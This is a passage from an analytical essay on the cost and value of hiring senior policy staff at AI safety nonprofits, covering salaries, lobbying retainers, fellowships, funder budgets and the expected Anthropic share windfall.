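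Senior people are scarcer than junior staff, so the field's gain from hiring one depends much more on where they come from. If GovAI hires the policy director of another AI safety nonprofit, that nonprofit may need a year to find a successor, or may never find one, and the field gains little from a $416,000 post. If the recruit would otherwise have joined a defence contractor, the field gains all of their work. The gain from hiring policy leads at AI companies is harder to judge, since some of them would have worked on safety there. A funder who cares about the whole field should pay more for a recruit from outside it, but the hiring nonprofit has no particular reason to care where the recruit comes from.

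### What organisations say a hire is worth

One way to judge whether a senior hire is worth three or six junior ones is to ask employers. Around 2018, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism asked leaders of organisations linked to effective altruism how much in donations would make up for losing a recent junior or senior hire for three years. The typical answers were far higher than the hires' salaries, and higher for senior hires than for junior ones.

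These surveys covered only staff whom the organisations had chosen and kept, not those who failed. No leader had to hand over any money, and an organisation that hopes to raise funds has a reason to say its staff are worth a lot. The answers also don't separate how good the people were from how much spare cash the organisation had, since a group with plenty of money will ask for more before giving up a good employee.

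*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* is a later attempt of this kind. A blogger asked readers with experience of AI alignment, especially in making grants, to value many kinds of goods, from journalists to think tanks, in terms of one extra technical researcher trained by a programme like MATS. The blogger dropped 11 of the 61 responses, mostly because the respondents had failed a question that tested whether they understood the task. The other 50 respondents also valued $1 million in the hands of a capable grantmaker, and the median answer implied that one researcher was worth $125,000.

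The results for policy are hard to believe. In effect, respondents valued improving US AI policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of likely outcomes at about $8.1 million, the same as 13 technical academics. One reader, who admitted to being biased, thought this far too low because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Respondents also valued the improvement the same as 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos, and another reader would rather have the video makers. The answers did form a sensible pattern, since respondents who valued think tanks highly also valued other policy work highly, but that doesn't show the valuations are right.

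A reader commenting on the survey complained that it offered only two kinds of policy worker, one heavily underqualified and the other heavily overqualified. The reader would have chosen one person with no special connections, but with enough time in government to know how it works, over more than ten of the survey's junior governance researchers. If that is right, a senior hire on $320,000 is worth the money in almost every cell of the table above. But this is one person's guess, and the reader gave no evidence for it.

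An employer's spending is a better guide to how it values senior staff than its survey answers, because money spent on one person can't be spent on others. One member of METR's policy staff earned $251,679 in 2024, enough to pay two and a half junior staff $100,000 each. METR evidently thought that person was worth at least as much as those juniors, though it may have been wrong.

### Buying part of a senior person's time

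A nonprofit that needs a former staff director's advice for a few hours a week doesn't need to hire one full-time. At a full-time salary of $320,000, one day a week costs $83,200 a year with overhead, or about 0.6 times as much as a junior employee. Half-time work costs $208,000, or 1.6 times as much. Hiring an adviser for one day a week probably doesn't push up other salaries, because colleagues rarely compare an adviser's fee with their own pay.

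#### Retained lobbyists

Lobbying firms charge more per hour than an employee costs, but a client can buy as few hours as it wants. A nonprofit can check the firms' federal filings to see what similar clients pay. The best-known figures are extreme. Freddie Mac paid Newt Gingrich's firm $25,000 a month, which would cover 2.3 junior staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation spends about $1.5 million a year on lobbying, which may include its own staff's time. That would pay for three or four senior staff on salaries of $320,000.

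Suppose a firm charges $10,000 a month for 20 hours of work, or $500 an hour. That comes to $120,000 a year, slightly less than a junior costs. The senior with a $320,000 salary costs $217 an hour over 1,920 hours, so the firm is cheaper for up to 832 hours a year, about 43 per cent of a full-time job. If hiring the senior would also cause $312,000 of pay spillover, the firm is cheaper for up to 76 per cent of a full-time job.

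That entire retainer would normally count as lobbying and would use about 16 per cent of the $745,000 yearly allowance for a charity of GovAI's size. Advice on how agencies work need not use any of the allowance, so a charity that mostly wants such advice would do better to hire an adviser than a lobbying firm.

#### Fellows and advisers

AI safety nonprofits have begun to copy general think tanks by taking on former officials for a limited time. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes Yvette Bourcicot as a senior fellow. She was Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army for Manpower and Reserve Affairs, helped write the Pentagon's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons, and has worked for Facebook and Airbnb. Part-time fellowships like the Frontier Security Institute's suit people who want to keep a security clearance or a company salary.

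Both sides can also learn whether a permanent job would suit them by working together for a few months. The employers MATS interviewed trusted having worked with someone, or a reference from a colleague they knew, far more than credentials or interviews. At the costs assumed above, a six-month fellowship would save about $38,000 per successful senior hire if it cut the chance of a bad hire from one in five to one in ten.

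Another organisation may pay the salary. Horizon has added a senior fellowship for 2027, aimed at people with 12 or more years of full-time work and extensive leadership experience. It pays at least $190,000, slightly above GovAI's midpoint, and the host organisation directs the work. Think tanks can be hosts, so one that attracted a fellow would get a year of a senior person's time for little more than the cost of a desk and supervision. However, Horizon does not require policy experience, so some of its senior fellows will be veteran engineers or doctors who have never worked in government. Horizon also runs a scheme that places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible, which some of the people a nonprofit would like as advisers may prefer.

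#### Divided loyalties and contact bans

A part-time adviser usually also works for someone else. A fellow whose main employer sells AI to the Pentagon will find it awkward to argue that the Pentagon should buy less of it, and may need the employer's consent to do so. A lobbying firm may represent an AI company that opposes the nonprofit's bill. Federal filings name the firm's other clients, so the nonprofit can check for conflicts before it signs, but only a contract clause can protect it if the firm later takes on a conflicting client. Full-time staff can have mixed motives too, such as hoping for a job at an AI company, but they have one employer at a time.

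Sharing a lobbyist also gives each client less access to the lobbyist's contacts. A former aide can ask an old boss for only so many meetings a year, and a lobbyist with ten clients has to divide those meetings among them.

Federal law delays or bans some of these contacts. Senior officials may not try to influence their old department on someone else's behalf for one year after leaving, or two years for cabinet secretaries. Highly paid former Senate aides may not lobby anyone in the Senate for a year, while the ban on their House counterparts covers only the office or committee they worked for. The ban is permanent for specific cases or contracts that an official worked on personally. Former officials may still explain to colleagues how the department works, whom to approach and which argument to lead with.

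The bans apply to full-time employees as well as part-time advisers, so a nonprofit that hires a Senate staff director in the week they leave will pay for contacts it can't use until the following year. A part-time contract for that first year would match the pay to the work the law allows. With $416,000, a think tank could buy one day a week of the former staff director's advice and hire two juniors for a total of $343,200, leaving $72,800 for about seven months of a lobbying firm on the terms above. If the adviser supervised the juniors, who need about five hours each, there would be no time left to advise anyone else.

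## Whether money or people is the limit

Counting a senior hire's cost in juniors makes sense only if the nonprofit could have spent the money on juniors. The limiting factor is whichever of money or people would add more if the nonprofit had more of it. Suppose a think tank has raised $2 million for the year and spent $1.5 million on everyone it can usefully hire and supervise. It then meets a former staff director who wants a salary of $320,000, which brings the full cost to $416,000. Hiring the director displaces nobody, because the money would otherwise have stayed in the bank. A think tank with good graduates waiting and a supervisor free would give up about three graduates to make the same hire.

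When suitable people are the limit, the main loss from hiring someone is the work they would have done elsewhere. The money spent on them matters too, because the think tank could have saved it for next year. But if much more money is about to reach the field, a dollar will probably do less good next year than now, which favours hiring whoever is available.

A director can find out whether money or people is the limit by asking the main funder whether it would pay for the post on top of its existing grant. If it would, the hire takes no money from the nonprofit's other work. The funder could still give less to another nonprofit as a result, so the answer for the whole field depends on whether funders have unspent money.

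### How much money there is

One estimate puts philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at about $1.6 billion, with $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving and $400 million from everyone else. It excludes some groups loosely connected to safety and has no further breakdown. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking funds from the grantmaking platform Manifund, can be used to check this estimate.

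| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How a nonprofit gets a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mostly through the funder's own research |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | No way to apply |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Funder's own research, occasional open calls |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Mostly through the funder's own research |
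| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Open applications |
| Seven smaller funders | At least $32 million | $138 million | Varies |

The 2026 column adds up to $1.85 billion, but that counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot Impact and BlueDot then makes its own grants. Some figures are targets, such as Longview's $200 million, which came from hiring material it has since taken down. Macroscopic's figure also covers animal welfare. By November, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, still hadn't published a list of the AI grants it had been finalising in June. Without the foundation's figure, the total is $1.6 billion.

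Coefficient Giving's share is 54 per cent on Manifund's figures and 75 per cent on the other estimate. The second looks too high. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the funder is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes. About half of that is for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The remaining $1 billion or so has to cover AI, animal welfare, pandemics and everything else, so it can't include $1.2 billion for AI safety. A total of between $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion seems more likely.

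Thirty senior policy hires at $416,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year, or 1 per cent of the lower figure. If each hire also led to $312,000 of raises for colleagues, the total would be $21.8 million. Either sum is small for the field as a whole, though most of the field's money goes to technical research and nobody has published a total for policy work.

### Anthropic's share listing

Much more money may follow. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what its owners have promised to give. The seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so no charity can enforce them. Staff have pledged roughly $23 billion in shares,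 which Anthropic will match with about $53 billion more. Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of the company, worth $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it controls, but hasn't said when the fund will start giving.

Very little of this can pay a salary yet. Most staff cannot sell their shares for up to 180 days after the offering, until mid-May 2027, and the founders cannot sell for up to a year. According to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many staff can neither sell nor give away most of their shares before spring. However, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former staff, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Those shares were worth $27.6 billion at the price on 23 November. Holders can sell further blocks on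 15 December and on three dates in January and February, and a much larger one after Anthropic publishes its annual results.

No one knows how much money will go to AI safety. People who work on the question estimate that $40 billion to over $100 billion is available for it, mostly from Anthropic. Donors may also take years to give. Anthropic staff can put shares in a donor-advised fund, which gives them the tax deduction immediately and never requires them to pass the money on. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a philanthropy editor says that very rich people tend to give little at first because they are busy.

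The field has planned around promised money before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable vehicle, made large promises to nonprofits and then collapsed with his exchange. Some people who had left their jobs to start new organisations then had to compete for fewer grants. A repeat is unlikely, because Anthropic has real revenue and nobody is likely to claw back gifts of shares that its staff earned legally. Still, if a nonprofit hires a staff director on the strength of a pledge and the donor revokes it, the director could lose the job.

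### Leicht's case for recruiting early

In *The Flood*, an essay written some months before the listing, Anton Leicht expects newly rich staff at AI companies to spend heavily on AI politics and to find only a handful of advocacy groups able to take the money. He thinks a group can use it well if it has been in Washington for a while, has tested and polled its messages, and has recruited trusted senior operatives with "very deep DC reputation". All of this takes time, so groups that want to be ready for the 2027 Congress and the presidential primaries have to start hiring before the donors can sell their shares.

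The essay's best example is a Democratic primary in New York, where supporters of Alex Bores, a state legislator who campaigned on AI safety, spent $19 million on his race for Congress. He still lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Campaign spending and salaries come from legally separate funds, but the same sum would have covered the full cost of about 45 senior people for a year. Leicht's other example is a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran adverts against Trahan over it. A politician who wanted to discuss such a trade had no well-funded safety group to talk to, and Leicht wants several such groups, each able to speak to a different political camp.

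One lost primary doesn't prove much, and Leicht admits he likes the draft bill. He also has no count of the operatives he wants. But his diagnosis goes beyond scarcity. He thinks the talent shortage is serious but solvable, and that control is the harder problem. Good operatives may be persuaded about AI risk, but they won't take orders from funders on tactics. A funder who insists on both agreement about the risk and control over tactics will find almost nobody. This fits what happened at the Center for AI Policy, which found experienced people once it stopped requiring them to know the subject already.

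His argument applies most directly to groups that lobby or support candidates. GovAI can spend only a small part of its budget on lobbying, but it needs a reputation in Washington so that officials will read its research and return its calls. A new recruit also needs time to build that kind of reputation, and a larger grant can't speed this up.

### Money that doesn't reach policy groups

Some groups would still say, with reason, that they are short of money, because a grantmaker needs time to read a proposal before a foundation's money can pay a salary. Manifund's staffing estimates for the 13 funders add up to about 140 full-time people, but that includes operations and communications staff. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team shows how a lack of grantmakers can hold back funding. The team tripled in size in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than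 $140 million in 2025. There was no obvious fall in what each dollar achieved, so good projects had been available before the team grew. Coefficient Giving has also said that it spent too slowly in 2024, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff itself.

That evidence concerns technical research, where proposals are easier to compare. Policy groups face an extra difficulty because the five largest funders in the table find most or all of their grantees themselves. A former Senate aide who starts a group and knows nobody at these funders has almost nowhere to apply for a large grant. In September, Coefficient Giving opened one route, Project Tailwind, which looks for people to found new organisations and offers funding from $200,000.

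Smaller funders do take applications, but their grants are too small to pay a senior hire for two years, which would cost $832,000 at $416,000 a year. The Transformative AI Fund rarely gives more than $300,000. BlueDot gives new projects at most $200,000, for up to a year. In its main round of 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, an average of $549,000. That would employ one such person for 16 months, with nothing left for other staff.

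Donors can't or won't support some kinds of work. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, can give little to lobbying groups because of its tax status. By early 2025 it had also stopped funding many think tanks that lean Republican and many outside the United States. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August, and according to Manifund, one reason it gave was friction over grants for work close to policy. Anthropic's staff can support lobbying groups as individuals. Anthropic itself gave $40 million this year to a single advocacy group, Public First Action, which is the narrow channel that Leicht worries about.

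People are probably the limit for a research charity that the main funders already know, but money is often the limit for a new lobbying group, or for one whose politics those funders find awkward. For example, a conservative think tank with two former staff directors and four months of cash needs funding rather than advice about recruitment.

### New people or the same few

If people are the limit, a raise that only moves staff from one nonprofit to another does little for the field.

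In a hypothetical field of three think tanks, each has four senior policy posts, two of them vacant. The six people in post earn $187,500 each. One think tank raises its salary for these posts to $256,000 and fills its vacancies with two people from the others. Its director will tell funders that better pay worked, but the field still has six senior people and now spends $274,000 a year more on them. When the other two think tanks match that salary to keep their remaining staff, the extra cost reaches $411,000 a year.

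What the raise achieves depends on how many outsiders the new salary attracts once all three think tanks pay it:

| Recruits from outside the field | Extra salaries per year | Extra salaries per recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $411,000 | |
| 1 | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| 3 | $1,179,000 | $393,000 |
| 6 | $1,947,000 | $324,500 |

In general, each outsider costs *w* + *nR*/*k*, where *w* is the new salary, *n* the number of people already in post, *R* their raise and *k* the number of outsiders recruited. The raise is poor value if it brings in one recruit, but with six, each costs about what Anthropic pays one national security lead. The first raise may do some good even if it brings in nobody from outside, because it may keep one of the six from leaving for a company, and someone who moves to another nonprofit may do better work there.

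It is unclear which row is realistic. The Frontier Security Institute and the Center for AI Policy both hired from outside the field, so outsiders can evidently be recruited. But the two think tanks that lost staff in the example would have good reason to approach the same people.

The salary needed to hire someone also depends on what rival employers pay. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, written in November 2025 about safety staff in general, predicts that hiring will get more expensive as AI companies' valuations and pay rise. If so, the salary that attracts six outsiders this year may attract three next year.

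### Donors who own the rival bidder

The donations that may pay for these salaries would come from employees of the companies that compete for the same people. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold a reported $232 billion in shares, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is an average of about $44 million each, though early staff will own far more than recent ones.

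A higher Anthropic share price increases both donors' gifts and the pay nonprofits compete with, but it increases the gifts proportionally more. Suppose Anthropic offers $320,000 in salary and shares worth $160,000 a year. If the price halves, a donor's unsold shares are worth half as much to a charity, while the offer only falls from $480,000 to $400,000. A nonprofit funded by such gifts that set its salaries in a good year would lose half its income and still face nearly the same competition. TNW makes a related point that budgets for auditing AI companies would shrink with the companies' value. The price has been volatile enough to take this risk seriously, as Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Nonprofits can protect themselves by selling donated shares immediately and keeping a reserve.

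Critics worry more about independence. A commenter quoted by Transformer said it would be easy to portray groups that accept such money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. Others fear groupthink, since staff at many safety nonprofits already share a worldview with Anthropic's staff. Coefficient Giving provides most of Transformer's funding, which Transformer discloses.

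Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, were early investors in Anthropic but moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it. Coefficient Giving also says that it and Good Ventures will by default give away any shares they acquire in AI companies, to keep its policy funding independent. These steps remove a financial interest but don't address the charge about worldview. Nobody has shown that a donor changed a think tank's conclusions.

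Nonprofits differ on which money from the AI industry they accept. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and the Astralis Foundation refuses money from any employee of a major AI company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees when Transformer asked in March.

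This affects recruitment directly. A former official who testifies about a bill that Anthropic supports will have to say who pays their salary, which a senator's staff will already know. A nonprofit with a strict rule against AI company money can offer that person more credibility but less pay. For such a group, the billions at Anthropic are irrelevant, and the $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion is a better guide to the available funding, minus whatever part of it also comes from AI companies.

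### What the person would have done instead

Hiring someone also takes them away from other work, and the value of that work varies greatly with the job they leave. When an official leaves, the government loses the difference between their work and their successor's, plus the work that goes undone while the post is empty. That loss can be large in an office that deals with AI. Berger says that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, so a nonprofit that hired one of their managers might weaken the institution it hoped to influence. Hiring one of the many officials who have already left takes nothing further from the government, so nonprofits that want to do good as well as fill a post should start with them.

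Someone who leaves a general think tank for an AI safety nonprofit gives up less pay than someone who leaves a company, but may lose more of their audience. A senior fellow at CSIS can brief both parties without anyone asking about effective altruism. If the fellow moves, CSIS may fill the vacancy with a specialist in something else and lose an established voice on AI. A funder might do better to pay for the fellow's time at CSIS. The move makes more sense for someone whose current employer leaves them little time for AI, or who wants to lead a team that a larger institution wouldn't give them.

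#### One more seat at a company

The question is hardest for AI companies, because they also work on AI risk. The case for choosing a nonprofit instead is that one more person changes more there. Anthropic already had a head of global affairs and was hiring several national security leads in 2026. Another lead would have colleagues who could do much of the same work, and if that person turned the job down, the company would probably hire someone nearly as good. GovAI's six-person Washington office was looking for its first dedicated lead. That person decides what the office works on and whom it hires, and if nobody suitable takes the job, the work may wait a year. The same reasoning favours a senior government post with authority over AI, because the official can bind every company.

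The argument for working at a company is that companies build the systems. A policy lead can persuade Anthropic to delay a release or accept an outside audit, while a think tank can only recommend it, and a little influence over a company worth $1.5 trillion might matter more than a lot of influence over an office of six. The strength of this argument depends on whether the company would listen. A national security lead whose job is to argue for the company's positions in Washington doesn't take part when engineers decide how to test a model, and can't publish a disagreement without permission. But moving someone with real authority over safety decisions to a nonprofit could easily be a mistake.

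Company staff can also give money away. Suppose a former official joins Anthropic, receives $160,000 in shares a year and pledges half of them. Anthropic matches newer employees' pledges one for one, so charities would get $160,000 a year, enough to pay for a junior researcher and leave $30,000 over. For a lobbying group that the big funders won't fund, that might be worth more than the official's time. It would do little for a think tank in GovAI's position last summer, when it had budgeted the salary but was still looking for someone to hire.
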